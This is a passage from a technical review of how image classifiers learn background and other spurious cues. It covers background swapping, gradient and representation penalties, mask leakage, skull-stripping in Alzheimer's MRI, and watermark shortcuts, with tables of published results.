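P′(*F*, *B*, *Y*) = P(*F*, *Y*) × P(*B*), and therefore P′(*Y* | *F*, *B*) = P(*Y* | *F*).

The best possible classifier for pictures with swapped backgrounds is the best classifier that uses only the foreground, so swapping discards the same information as masking.

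### Random backgrounds in ImageNet-9

Xiao and colleagues trained one ResNet-50 on images with each object pasted onto a background from a random class, and another on images with each object pasted onto a background from the object's own class.

| Test pictures | Trained on original pictures | Trained on same-class backgrounds | Trained on random backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.0% | 75.0% | 73.2% |
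| Same-class background | 73.8% | 74.4% | 71.3% |
| Random background | 53.6% | 51.4% | 71.5% |
| Background of the next class | 48.8% | 45.4% | 71.1% |
| Background only | 40.5% | 41.6% | 14.6% |

Training on images with random backgrounds raised accuracy on such images by 17.3 percentage points according to the paper's main text, or 18.0 according to its full results. The resulting classifier's accuracy barely depended on the object's background, and it fell nearly to the 11% expected from guessing when the classifier was shown only backgrounds.

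Accuracy on the original pictures fell by 12.7 points. Lost context seems to explain little of this drop, because the network trained on same-class backgrounds, which still predicted the class, lost 10.9 points. The crude pasting is a more likely cause, so better pasting, or keeping some original pictures in the training set, might avoid much of the loss.

### Factual and counterfactual pictures

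Chang, Adam and Goldenberg (2021), in *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation*, kept the original pictures and added two altered versions of each. A *factual* picture keeps the object and its label but has a new background. A *counterfactual* picture keeps the background and has the object painted over, so the old label should no longer apply. With *y* as the original label, the loss is

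loss = −log P(*y* | original) − log P(*y* | factual) − log(1 − P(*y* | counterfactual)).

If the network still gives "cow" a probability of 0.9 for an empty pasture, the last term adds 2.3 to the loss. At a probability of 0.1 it adds only 0.1.

The table shows accuracy on ImageNet-9 and Waterbirds, and AUC on Beery and colleagues' camera-trap pictures. In the last row, the method for filling erased regions differs between datasets.

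| Added pictures | ImageNet-9, original | ImageNet-9, next-class background | Waterbirds, matching scene | Waterbirds, other scene | Camera traps, familiar places | Camera traps, new places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0% | 47.5% | 98.4% | 76.1% | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Counterfactual, filled by a generative model | 80.5% | 50.0% | 95.2% | 85.6% | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| Factual, with shuffled background pixels | 83.5% | 53.3% | 98.4% | 79.6% | 0.84 | 0.71 |
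| Both kinds | 81.2% | 54.2% | 94.8% | 89.6% | 0.85 | 0.72 |

Factual pictures improved accuracy even on the original ImageNet-9 pictures, perhaps because the network saw each object more often. Counterfactual pictures helped more on Waterbirds but lowered accuracy on matching scenes. The loss may be partly responsible for that drop. With only two classes, "not a landbird" means "waterbird", so the last term rewards the network for associating an empty forest with waterbirds.

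The gain at new camera-trap locations was small compared with the variation between training runs. Cropping, which also enlarges small animals, helped far more in Vyskočil and Picek's experiments, but they measured accuracy, not AUC.

### AutoBackSwap

Chang and colleagues needed an outline or rectangle for every training picture they altered. Roder and Schweighofer reduced this work in AutoBackSwap, which has five steps:

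1. **Label.** A person marks the object in a few hundred pictures, on a grid of 16 by 16 squares. For Waterbirds, one annotator marked 287 pictures in a little over four hours.
2. **Detect.** A small network learns from these examples and then marks the foreground in all the training pictures.
3. **Fill in.** The program cuts out each object, and a generative model fills the hole to make a complete background.
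4. **Recombine.** The program rotates, resizes and shifts a foreground, then pastes it onto a randomly chosen background.
5. **Train.** The classifier learns from the new pictures with the usual average loss.

Roder and Schweighofer use two masks for each picture. A strict mask cuts out the object with as little background as possible. A generous mask removes the object from the background, so that no part of it, such as a wing or tail, remains for the generative model to extend.

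To choose a background, the program picks a class at random, then takes the background from a picture of that class. In Waterbirds, 95% of waterbirds and 5% of landbirds appear on water, so each pasted bird gets a water scene with probability (95% + 5%) / 2 = 50%, whatever its class. This doesn't require labels for which scenes show water.

The table shows ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds after training with and without the 240 birds on mismatched scenes. The last three models were not trained on Waterbirds, so their scores are the same in both columns.

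| Method | All groups in training | Without the rare groups |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| Minimising the worst group's loss | 82.2% | 27.6% |
| Retraining the last layer on balanced groups | 90.7% | 15.1% |
| Chang and colleagues | 85.7% | 79.1% |
| AutoBackSwap | 93.0% | 92.2% |
| Qwen3-VL | 70.6% | 70.6% |
| SAM 3 | 38.0% | 38.0% |
| CLIP | 31.5% | 31.5% |

With the rare groups left out of training, AutoBackSwap scored 13.1 points more than the method of Chang and colleagues, even though that method used exact outlines of the birds. Methods that give rare groups extra weight did worse than ordinary training, since they had no rare examples to weight. With a vision transformer, AutoBackSwap's lead over Chang and colleagues grew to 44 points (89.8% against 45.5%). Roder and Schweighofer tuned all the trained methods partly by worst-group accuracy on validation pictures,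 so even the results in the second column depend on some information about the rare groups.

The three models used without training on Waterbirds are CLIP, SAM 3 and Qwen3-VL. CLIP picks the class name that best matches the picture. SAM 3, a version of Segment Anything that accepts text, outlines whatever matches each class name, and the class with the largest outlined area is the prediction. Qwen3-VL answers questions about pictures, and its prompt included an instruction to ignore the background. Without that instruction, its accuracy dropped significantly.

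CLIP's low score may understate how well it can classify birds. Rubinstein and colleagues reported a worst-group accuracy of 83.6% for CLIP on whole Waterbirds images, so the score probably depends heavily on the model version and the wording of the classes. The words "landbird" and "waterbird" might lead CLIP to rely on the background.

### Dogs in unfamiliar scenes

Roder and Schweighofer also used Spawrious, a set of computer-generated pictures of four dog breeds in six kinds of scene. In its one-to-one tests, each breed appears mainly in its own scene during training, and one training picture in ten shows a scene that all breeds share. The breeds then appear in other scenes during testing. In the many-to-many tests, two breeds share one pair of scenes during training and the other two share another pair, and the breeds swap pairs for testing. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

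| Test | Ordinary training | Chang and colleagues | AutoBackSwap | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one, easy | 89.1% | 93.3% | 88.9% | 79.6% |
| One-to-one, medium | 34.5% | 70.4% | 72.5% | 90.3% |
| One-to-one, hard | 71.7% | 74.9% | 81.4% | 79.6% |
| Many-to-many, easy | 81.1% | 89.5% | 92.6% | 92.4% |
| Many-to-many, medium | 50.7% | 77.8% | 78.0% | 87.2% |
| Many-to-many, hard | 51.3% | 66.7% | 64.3% | 79.9% |

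AutoBackSwap beat ordinary training by up to 38 points, but had no advantage on the easiest test. On the hardest many-to-many test, its accuracy on the worst group was only 64.3%. CLIP did better than every trained method on three of the six tests. Roder and Schweighofer suggest that this is because CLIP had seen many dogs during its training, without strong links between these breeds and these scenes.

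On a third dataset, with four kinds of vehicle in four settings, worst-group accuracy was 9.5% with ordinary training and 87.2% with AutoBackSwap. Using exact outlines instead of the detector's raised AutoBackSwap's accuracy to 90.1%, so the detector's errors lowered it by only 2.9 percentage points.

### How realistic the pictures have to be

Realistic filling contributes little to AutoBackSwap. On Waterbirds without the rare groups, filling with the background's average colour or its scrambled pixels, instead of a generative model's output, lowered worst-group accuracy by only about 2 points. Constant grey or random noise did somewhat worse. Realism probably matters little because a visible patch in the new background has no connection with the label of the bird pasted onto it.

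In counterfactual pictures, the filled patch is linked to the label. When Chang and colleagues filled it with shuffled pixels, accuracy on mismatched Waterbirds was 71.7%, worse than adding no pictures at all. Filling it with a generative model gave 85.6%. The network could probably detect the shuffled pixels and lower its score for the old label while still relying on the background.

AutoBackSwap is more sensitive to errors in the masks than to unrealistic filling. Accuracy falls only slightly if the annotators' squares include some scenery, but it falls sharply if the annotators include only squares that lie entirely within the bird, because the detector then learns to cut off the bird's edges.

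### Matching an object across generated scenes

Swapping can use only scenes that are already in the dataset. Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026), in *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, instead outlined each object with general-purpose models and had an image generator paint four new surroundings from prompts such as "lake" or "forest". Before teaching the network any labels, they trained it to give two versions of the same object similar internal representations. For one version, the loss is

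loss = −log [exp(*s*₊ / *τ*) / Σ exp(*s* / *τ*)].

Here *s*₊ is the similarity to the other version of the same object, the sum runs over all the other pictures in the batch, including that version, and *τ* is 0.2. Suppose the batch contains a heron at a lake, the same heron in a forest, and a woodpecker at a lake. If the network mostly represents the scene, the heron at the lake might have a similarity of 0.2 to the other heron and 0.8 to the woodpecker, which gives a loss of 3.05. If it mostly represents the bird, the two similarities are swapped and the loss is 0.05.

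Afterwards, Yadav and colleagues trained the network on the labels, first with equal weight for each group and then with more weight on the worst-performing group. They used Waterbirds and two other benchmarks in which the surroundings change, MetaShift and NICO++.

| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | MetaShift | NICO++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 70.8% | 61.3% | 74.9% |
| Best earlier method in their comparison | 92.4% | 78.3% | 87.3% |
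| Generated scenes and matching | 92.5% | 81.7% | 87.4% |

The method's lead over the best earlier method is 3.4 points on MetaShift but negligible on Waterbirds and NICO++, where results varied more between runs than between these methods. Without the matching stage, accuracy on Waterbirds was 89.6%, so matching improves accuracy beyond what the new pictures achieve alone. The method's Waterbirds score is no higher than AutoBackSwap's, even though it uses group labels in training and AutoBackSwap does not. New scenes might have a clearer advantage when the training backgrounds are less varied than those the classifier encounters in use.

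### Penalising influence from the background

Another approach leaves the pictures alone and penalises the network for reacting to the background. The *gradient* of an output with respect to a pixel is the rate at which the output changes when that pixel changes slightly. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2017) introduced a penalty on gradients outside a mask. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), who tested it in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, give a version for two classes, which amounts to

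loss = classification loss + *λ* × Σ [∂(log *p*₀ + log *p*₁) / ∂*x*ⱼ]².

The sum runs over the background pixels *x*ⱼ, *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the probabilities of the two classes, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. If *z* is the score of class 1 minus the score of class 0, the expression in square brackets equals

(1 − 2*p*₁) × ∂*z* / ∂*x*ⱼ.

This is zero when *p*₁ = 0.5, however strongly the background affects *z*, so the penalty vanishes for pictures to which the network assigns both classes equal probability. A later version, GradMask, avoids this problem by penalising the gradient of the difference in scores. Chang and colleagues found that the original form worked poorly and used a variant of GradMask instead.

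All these penalties measure only the effect of tiny changes to the image. Suppose a network answered "waterbird" whenever more than half the background was blue. For nearly every picture, slightly changing one pixel would not change the answer, so the gradient would be zero, even though replacing the whole background could reverse the answer.

On the camera-trap pictures, however, the penalty alone raised the AUC at new locations from 0.70 to 0.72, slightly more than any single kind of altered picture did. Combining the penalty with counterfactual pictures raised the AUC to 0.74. On mismatched Waterbirds, the penalty alone added only 1.5 points.

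Venkataramani, Dutta and colleagues, in *Causal Feature Alignment*, compare internal representations instead of gradients. They first train a network as usual and keep a frozen copy, *φ*₀. They then continue training the part that produces the representation, *φ*, so that a whole picture *x* gets nearly the same representation as its foreground *x*_F gets from the frozen copy:

loss = [1 − cosine of the angle between *φ*₀(*x*_F) and *φ*(*x*)] + *λ* × classification loss.

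Training a classifier this way requires masks for only part of the training set, and accuracy levelled off once about 20% of the images had them. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose to 93.0%, and it stayed at about 93% when Venkataramani and colleagues put the birds in front of new backgrounds such as mountains and dams. So the network had learned to ignore at least some backgrounds that weren't in its training set.

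On ImageNet-9, the method raised accuracy on random backgrounds from 72.2% to 78.4% and lowered it on original pictures by only 0.2 points. The network was pretrained on ImageNet and its later training still included unaltered pictures, which probably explains why it avoided the large drop that Xiao and colleagues observed. It also gained much less accuracy on random backgrounds than Xiao and colleagues' network did, though theirs started from a lower accuracy.

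### Influence maps and accuracy in chest X-rays

Researchers often inspect *saliency maps*, which highlight the pixels that most affect a prediction, to decide whether a medical classifier uses the right anatomy. Viviano and colleagues tested whether moving this influence into the right region also improves accuracy on shifted data. They compared ordinary training with five methods that use masks in training and whole images in use:

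- *Masked training* shuffles the pixels outside the mask.
- *ActDiff* penalises the distance between the representations of an image and its masked version.
- *Adversarial training* adds a second network that tries to tell those two representations apart, and rewards the classifier for fooling it.
- *GradMask* and *Right for the Right Reasons* (RRR) penalise gradients outside the mask.

In a simple test, the network had to decide whether a picture contained one cross or two. A small box in one of the bottom corners indicated the right answer in training but the wrong one in testing. After ordinary training, the network had an AUC of 0 because it relied on the box. All five methods reduced this error, although the two gradient penalties made training unstable. Networks whose influential pixels lay on the crosses also tended to be more accurate.

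Viviano and colleagues then built two tasks from real X-rays. The first was to detect enlarged hearts. In the training set, 90% of the patients with the condition came from the PadChest collection and 10% from a US collection, and the test set reversed these shares. The mask hid the edges of the image, including the shoulders, which earlier classifiers had relied on. The second task was to detect pneumonia. In the training set, 90% of the positive images had the same beam direction, and the test set had the opposite pattern. The masks for this task were boxes around the diseased areas. Each task also had a balanced version without the misleading correlation.

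The overlap score compares the mask with an equal number of the most influential pixels. It is the number of pixels in both sets divided by the number in at least one of them, so 1 is a perfect match. The table shows this score for gradient-based maps.

| Training | Heart, shifted: AUC | Overlap | Heart, balanced: AUC | Pneumonia, shifted: AUC | Overlap | Pneumonia, balanced: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
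| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.93 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.76 |
| Masked training | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.60 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.75 |
| RRR | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.93 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.75 |

Some of the methods helped under a shift. On pneumonia, the ordinarily trained classifier had an AUC of 0.20, far below chance, because the beam direction now predicted the wrong label. ActDiff raised the AUC to 0.68. The gains for enlarged hearts were at most 0.07, and the results varied considerably between runs. On balanced data, the methods mostly made no difference or made results worse.

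Classifiers with better saliency maps did not reliably perform better. ActDiff had the highest AUC on the shifted pneumonia data, but its saliency maps had less overlap than those from ordinary training. GradMask had the most overlap on that data but did no better than chance. For enlarged hearts, masked training was the most accurate of the six methods, although it had slightly less overlap than ordinary training.

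Viviano and colleagues offer two explanations. A filter that a network learns inside the mask may also respond to similar patterns outside it. Or the misleading cue may be inside the mask, as differences in image quality are.

The training sets were small and the shifts were severe, so the link between saliency and accuracy could be stronger elsewhere. The comparison also favoured the masks in one respect, because Viviano and colleagues chose settings and decided when to stop training using validation images with the same reversed correlation as the test images. A developer who doesn't know how a cue will change wouldn't have such images.

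Chang and colleagues saw a similar pattern in photographs. On mismatched Waterbirds, a strong gradient penalty raised their measure of overlap from 48.8 to 57.7 but lowered accuracy from 76.1% to 72.4%. Across all their models, overlap explained 40% of the variation in accuracy on ImageNet-9 with next-class backgrounds, but only 8% on mismatched Waterbirds. Changing the background and measuring the result is therefore a more reliable test of whether a network has learned to ignore the background than checking whether a map highlights the bird.

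### When the foreground does not determine the label

All these methods assume that the foreground alone determines the label. Roder and Schweighofer state this assumption explicitly. It holds by design in Waterbirds, where a gull is still a gull in a forest, but it may not hold for a tiny object that people recognise by its surroundings, such as an ice hockey puck.

Suppose a dataset contains equal numbers of pucks on ice and lens caps on tables, and the two look identical as small dark discs. A classifier that sees whole pictures can separate them perfectly by their backgrounds. After the backgrounds are swapped at random, half of the discs on ice have the label "lens cap", so no classifier can do better than 50%, even with unlimited data. If these two classes are a small part of the dataset, average accuracy will barely fall.

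Swapping backgrounds can also make labels false. Suppose a program cuts the lungs out of an X-ray with an effusion and leaves fluid behind. If it pastes those lungs onto a healthy patient's surroundings, the new picture keeps the label "effusion" even though some or all of the visible fluid is gone. If it pastes healthy lungs onto the surroundings with the fluid, the label becomes "healthy". A counterfactual picture with the lungs erased and the fluid left in is also mislabeled, because the network is trained to answer "no effusion". In each case, the classifier is trained to ignore a sign of the disease.

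## What masks leak and what they cut away

Even a perfect lung mask removes fluid around the lungs. Real masks are imperfect, so they also cut away parts of the lungs. Masking also adds an artificial edge and an area of blank pixels, both of which can affect the classifier.

### The outline as a new feature

Blacking out a picture's background leaves the outline of the mask in the image, and that outline can give a classifier information about the background or about whoever drew the mask.

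Some of the information in a mask's shape is harmless, since a puffin's silhouette is a property of the puffin. But the shape can distort tests that erase the object. On ImageNet-9, networks trained with the object blacked out along its outline were much more accurate than those trained with a black rectangle over it. The rectangle also hides more of the scene, so the outline probably explains only part of the difference. In *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022) warn that such leaks bias estimates of what a model relies on. If a network recognises a dog from a dog-shaped hole, the tester may wrongly conclude that it used the background.

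Outlines are more dangerous when they differ between classes for reasons unrelated to the object. After Sourget and colleagues slightly enlarged the visible disc in the glaucoma images, for example, the glaucoma model separated the classes perfectly.

### Brain scans with and without the skull

Researchers who study brain scans often delete the skull and everything else around the brain, a step called *skull-stripping*. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues, 2025) examined how this affects networks that detect Alzheimer's disease. The study used 990 scans from 159 patients and 990 scans from 201 people without the disease, matched for age and sex. Each person's scans all went into the same part of the data, so no network could do well in testing by recognising someone from training.

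The researchers prepared each scan with and without the skull. They also made black-and-white versions by turning every point brighter than a threshold white and every other point black. This removes texture, including the contrast between grey and white matter. The thresholds were 13.75%, 27.5% and 41.25% of the typical brightness of white matter. At the lowest threshold, the networks had mainly the brain's volume and outline to work with. At higher thresholds, they also used the ventricles (fluid-filled cavities) and the region around the hippocampus.

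The table gives average accuracies over up to 30 training runs. The last two columns, from Tinauer and colleagues' supplement, give the same networks' accuracies on scans from two Austrian studies.

| Version of the scan | Skull kept | Skull removed | Austrian scans, skull kept | Austrian scans, skull removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full texture | 71.1% | 81.6% | 72.3% | 72.9% |
| Black and white, 13.75% | about 63% | 78.1% | 52.5% | 58.5% |
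| Black and white, 27.5% | 72.7% | 79.6% | 51.9% | 52.2% |
| Black and white, 41.25% | 78.0% | 81.6% | 69.5% | about 68% |

Removing the skull raised accuracy by 10.5 points. Removing the texture as well lowered it by at most 3.5 points, so the networks depended little on texture. Maps showed that the most influential points lay mostly along the edge of the brain. Tinauer and colleagues conclude that the networks relied on the contour that skull-stripping creates, and call this a shortcut.

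But Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain, and doctors already use brain volume, especially that of the hippocampus, as a marker of the disease. The contour of a shrunken brain is therefore evidence of illness, and skull-stripping may only make that evidence easier for a network to find. One result in the table supports this. With the skull in place, the black-and-white scans at the highest threshold gave 78.0%, nearly 7 points more than the full scans. Those images contain no contour from skull-stripping, so making the brain's shape easier to see seems to help a small network even when nothing is cut away.

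The Austrian scans came from 178 patients and 304 people without the disease. On these scans, the gain from skull-stripping almost vanished, with 72.9% for stripped scans against 72.3% for whole ones. Networks given whole scans did about as well as before, while those given stripped scans lost almost 9 points. Tinauer and colleagues had prepared both collections in the same way, but they found that the stripped brains differed systematically in volume between the collections, while the unstripped scans did not. The researchers suggest that this difference caused much of the loss.

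A small change in the mask can lower a network's accuracy, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose a network diagnoses Alzheimer's disease whenever the masked brain is smaller than 1,150 ml. Healthy brains average 1,200 ml and patients' brains 1,100 ml, with a standard deviation of 60 ml in each group, so the network is right 80% of the time. At another hospital, the masking program leaves an extra millimetre of tissue around the brain, which adds about 50 ml to a brain of this size. The network is now right for 95% of healthy people but only 50% of patients, or 73% on average.

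A uniform offset can't fully explain the Austrian results, though. It should raise accuracy for one group and lower it for the other, but accuracy fell for both, from 81% to 71% for patients and from 82% to about 75% for controls. Accuracy on two of the black-and-white versions also fell to near chance with the skull in place, even though the volumes matched there. The patients and controls came from separate studies, so other differences between those studies may have contributed.

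Both readings of the experiment can be partly right. The shrinkage is real, but the network measures it from an outline whose position depends on the stripping program and its input scans.

### Blank pixels as unfamiliar input

Convolutional networks compute their features by sliding small filters across the image, and many of these filters respond to edges. A simple edge filter subtracts each pixel's brightness from its neighbour's. Where a bird with brightness 120 meets a background with brightness 100, the filter returns 20. If a mask turns the background black, the filter returns 120. Balasubramanian and Feizi found unusually strong activity along the mask's edge in the early layers of ResNet-50, and they suspect that edge filters are the cause.

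Such responses can push the network towards unrelated classes. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out small squares in ImageNet photographs, and ResNet-50 increasingly predicted "crossword puzzle", "maze" or "carton". Once a quarter of the picture was black, its predictions were largely unrelated to the subject. They also changed quickly when the least important squares were blacked out first, so the loss of useful information was probably not the main reason. Kang and colleagues avoided this missingness bias by leaving patches out.

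Changing the fill colour does not solve the problem. Jain and colleagues tried the average colour of the dataset, a random colour for each picture and a random colour for each pixel, with similar results. Blurring the squares reduced the bias, but a blurred region still contains information, and a person could roughly make out the subject in some fully blurred pictures.

Vision transformers are less affected. When patches were deleted instead of blacked out, a transformer usually kept its original prediction or switched to a related class. It did worse with black squares, but still much better than ResNet-50. This agrees with the bird experiments of Aniraj and colleagues, in which masking only the test images hurt a convolutional network much more than a transformer.

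Scattered squares are an extreme case. A background mask usually leaves one connected black area, and Jain and colleagues found less bias with very large squares. In a more realistic experiment, they removed the people from 21,634 photographs and checked whether a network still listed the same other objects. ResNet-50's list changed more often than the transformer's.

Developers who use convolutional networks can train them on masked pictures, so that black areas become familiar. When Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 with half of each picture blacked out, most of the bias disappeared. *Layer masking*, which Balasubramanian and Feizi propose, works on a network that has already finished training:

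1. Before each filter is applied, the program fills a narrow strip beyond the mask's edge with the average of the neighbouring visible values, so there is no sudden jump to black.
2. The filter runs on the padded image.
3. The program updates the mask to match the filter's output, and keeps every position that depends on at least one visible pixel.
4. The final average over the picture counts only the positions that the mask keeps.

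With this method, ResNet-50 stayed above 70% accuracy on ImageNet with up to half of the small squares removed.

Training on masked pictures reduces the bias from black pixels by making black areas familiar, but it may worsen the leak through the outline, because the network can also learn which outlines go with which labels. Layer masking avoids this drawback. Balasubramanian and Feizi argue that adding masked pictures to the training data is not enough to stop a network from relying on the mask's shape.

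### When the segmenter removes the disease

Healthy lungs look dark on an X-ray because they contain mostly air, while the heart and the tissue below the lungs look bright. Pneumonia fills parts of the lung with fluid, which makes those parts look bright too. A segmentation model that has learned that lungs are dark may therefore leave the diseased part out of its outline of the lung, and the classifier then loses the best evidence of pneumonia. The classifier may even learn that a missing piece of lung means pneumonia, which would stop working if a better segmentation model replaced the first one.

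A lung mask can leave out all the visible disease and still get a high Dice score, the usual measure of mask quality. Suppose the diseased part covers 3% of the lung, and a mask is perfect except that it leaves that part out. Its Dice score is 2 × 0.97 / (0.97 + 1) = 0.985. The best model in *Enhancing the Generalizability of Deep Learning–Based Models for Lung Field Segmentation* (Andrabi and Bhat, 2026) scored 0.9815 on a standard collection of chest X-rays. That is an excellent result, but the score alone does not show whether the remaining errors fall on healthy or diseased tissue.

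Masks of more varied images can be much worse. Motamed, Rogalla and Khalvati (2021), in *RANDGAN*, needed lung masks for a collection of COVID-19, pneumonia and normal X-rays from several sources. They trained a segmentation model on 138 X-rays from a tuberculosis screening programme and then on 850 images from the collection itself, chosen so that it saw diseased as well as healthy lungs. On 50 further images the model's Dice score was 0.83, and they published some of its failed masks. A score of 0.83 can mean very different things:

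| How the mask differs from the hand-drawn one | Share of the region lost | Unwanted area added |
|---|---|---|
| Lies entirely inside it | 29% | None |
| Has the same size but lies partly elsewhere | 17% | 17% |
| Contains all of it | None | 41% |

Neither study measured how much diseased lung the masks removed, and classifier results give only indirect evidence of it. Andrabi and Bhat cite a pneumonia classifier that was 97.4% accurate on whole X-rays and 95.4% accurate on segmented ones. The masks may have removed diseased tissue, or a shortcut that had helped the classifier on whole images. But Andrabi and Bhat also cite a study of a much larger collection in which classification was better on segmented images than on whole ones.

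Segmentation models can also fail under a distribution shift. Andrabi and Bhat note that developers usually train and test these models on the same dataset, and that accuracy often drops with different equipment, imaging protocols or patients. Aniraj and colleagues' bird segmenter got worse when only the background changed. A new scanner that makes the lung's edge harder to find can therefore alter the mask and, as a result, the classifier's answer.

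Andrabi and Bhat tried to make lung masks more reliable by giving the segmentation model each X-ray along with maps of its edges. The best Dice gains within the three collections they used were between 0.001 and 0.003. Scores also improved when they trained on one collection and tested on another. Gains this small would matter little to a classifier unless they were concentrated in difficult cases, such as lungs with severe disease.

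### Generous masks and bounding boxes

A developer can make a mask too large, which lets in some background but lowers the risk of cutting away part of the organ. A radiologist corrected every outline in Motamed and colleagues' hand-drawn masks and deliberately made it too large so that no part of the lung was missing. They recommend these masks for classification but not for measuring the lungs.

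They trained a model on normal X-rays and X-rays of other pneumonias, then tested whether it could recognise COVID-19 images as unlike either kind. With their masks, its AUC rose from 0.54 on whole images to 0.71 on segmented ones. Some of this gain could come from bad masks, because a lung with a piece missing also looks unlike anything in the training data, and such failures may be more common in COVID-19 images.

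Even a thin margin adds a fair amount of background. If an object fills a circle with a 50-pixel radius, a 5-pixel margin adds 21% to the visible area. That is acceptable when the unreliable cue is far from the organ, as with text in the corner of an X-ray, but less so when the scenery next to the animal is as misleading as the rest.

A bounding box goes further in the same direction. It rarely cuts off part of the object, and it reveals only the object's position, size and proportions, not its detailed outline. Resizing every crop to the same dimensions hides some of that information too. The box leaves background in its corners, but removing that background lowered overall accuracy on Vyskočil and Picek's camera-trap pictures.

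Sourget and colleagues found a similar pattern in chest X-rays. In the external test, models trained on a rectangle around the lungs outperformed models trained on outlined lungs for four of the five chest conditions, perhaps partly because a rectangle looks more like the whole X-rays in that test. In the internal glaucoma test, models trained on the outlined optic disc did better than those trained on a rectangle. The clinical sign of glaucoma lies entirely inside the disc, and the edge of the disc is much easier to find than the edge of a diseased lung.

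### Cues on the object itself

Masking the background cannot remove cues on the object itself, such as scanner noise in the pixels of the lungs.

Photographs have such cues too. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) noticed in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* that many of ImageNet's training pictures of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, usually the name of a carton factory or of someone to contact there. None of the carton pictures in the validation set has one. When they added a similar watermark to every validation picture, ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, but its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points. The watermark lies across the carton, so a program that cut out the carton would keep it, and cropping to the carton would make it larger.

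Larger and newer models were less sensitive, but none that Li and colleagues tested was immune. Versions of CLIP were 12 to 16 percentage points more accurate on the cartons with the watermark than without it, and CLIP's training images include watermarked cartons too.

### Removing one of two cues

Removing one cue can also make a network do worse when another cue fails. Li and colleagues built UrbanCars to study this, with the task of telling city cars, such as sedans, from country vehicles, such as trucks. In training, the background and the object beside the car each match the type of car in 95% of pictures, so both are misleading in only 0.25%.

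The first column of the table shows accuracy on pictures in the same proportions as the training set, and the other columns show accuracy when one or both cues are misleading. The methods in the second and third rows used labels for the background but not for the object beside the car.

| Training | Training proportions | Misleading background | Misleading object | Both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
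| Ordinary | 97.8% | 83.2% | 86.5% | 29.3% |
| Minimising the worst group's loss, background labels only | 96.0% | 91.8% | 69.1% | 39.5% |
| Discarding pictures until groups are equal, background labels only | 92.6% | 93.9% | 56.2% | 56.8% |
| Minimising the worst group's loss, both labels | 91.6% | 80.7% | 88.0% | 75.2% |
| Chang and colleagues | 96.8% | 80.8% | 97.2% | 77.4% |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7% | 94.6% | 94.0% | 90.8% |

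When given only background labels, both methods did better on misleading backgrounds but much worse on misleading objects. Li and colleagues interpret this as the models relying more on the object beside the car. Chang and colleagues' factual and counterfactual pictures instead removed nearly all sensitivity to the object, but slightly lowered accuracy on misleading backgrounds.

Part of this effect can occur even if the network relies on the remaining cue exactly as much as before. Suppose a network adds up evidence for the correct answer. The car contributes 1.5, the background contributes 3 if it matches and −3 if it misleads, and the other object likewise contributes 2 or −2. The network is right whenever the total is positive.

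| Cues | With the background | Without the background |
|---|---|---|
| Both match | 6.5 | 3.5 |
| Background misleads | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Object misleads | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| Both mislead | −3.5 | −0.5 |

When a picture contains a misleading object, a background that matches the correct class outweighs it. Removing the background leaves the object's weight unchanged, but the background no longer outweighs it, so the network gets the picture wrong.

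The UrbanCars results fit this explanation fairly well. When the groups were balanced by discarding pictures, accuracy with a misleading object was almost the same on matching backgrounds (56.2%) as on misleading ones (56.8%). Under ordinary training, it was 86.5% on matching backgrounds and 29.3% on misleading ones, an average of 57.9%. On average across both kinds of background, a misleading object lowered accuracy by about 33 points under ordinary training, 38 after balancing and 40 after minimising the worst group's loss. Reliance on the object therefore seems to have grown, but by much less than the drop from 86.5% to 56.2% or 69.1% suggests. Khani and Liang's example, in which a network put more weight on one cue after losing another, describes this smaller increase.

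In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) proves that in a simplified linear model, neutralising more cues never lowers worst-group accuracy but can lower the accuracy of individual groups. The table of results shows the same pattern. With background labels only, accuracy rose on pictures with two misleading cues and fell on those with a misleading object. Which change matters more depends on how often each combination occurs where the classifier is used.

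The evidence that removing the background increases reliance on other cues is weaker outside UrbanCars. Li and colleagues retrained the last layer of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet pictures with altered backgrounds. The network became slightly less sensitive to backgrounds, and the amount by which a watermark raised accuracy on cartons grew from 30 to 36 points. But ImageNet has only 50 validation pictures of cartons, so the change amounts to three pictures. Across all classes, the accuracy lost to the watermark fell from 25.4 to 25.0 points.

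Li and colleagues' own method, shown in the last row of the UrbanCars table, trains a separate output layer for each kind of altered picture. Another layer estimates which kind of change a new picture contains and weights the outputs accordingly. The method lost at most 6 points on any combination of cues, but the developer must know every cue in advance and have a way to alter it.

Alavi also analyses edits, such as replaced backgrounds, that a program proposes and an automatic check accepts. If the check lets through an edit that changes the correct label, the network learns from a wrongly labelled image. For example, a bad mask might cut the diseased part of the lung out of an X-ray that is still labelled "pneumonia". In the linear model, when the training data has no noise, a single such mistake can lead to a rule that ignores the object entirely.

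## Cropping medical images to the organ and testing at other hospitals

Lung masks can remove signs of disease, but researchers often mask or crop chest X-rays because the area outside the lungs can reveal which hospital took the image. The share of patients with a given disease differs greatly between hospitals, so a network that recognises the hospital can predict the disease without finding any sign of it.

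### Networks that recognise the hospital

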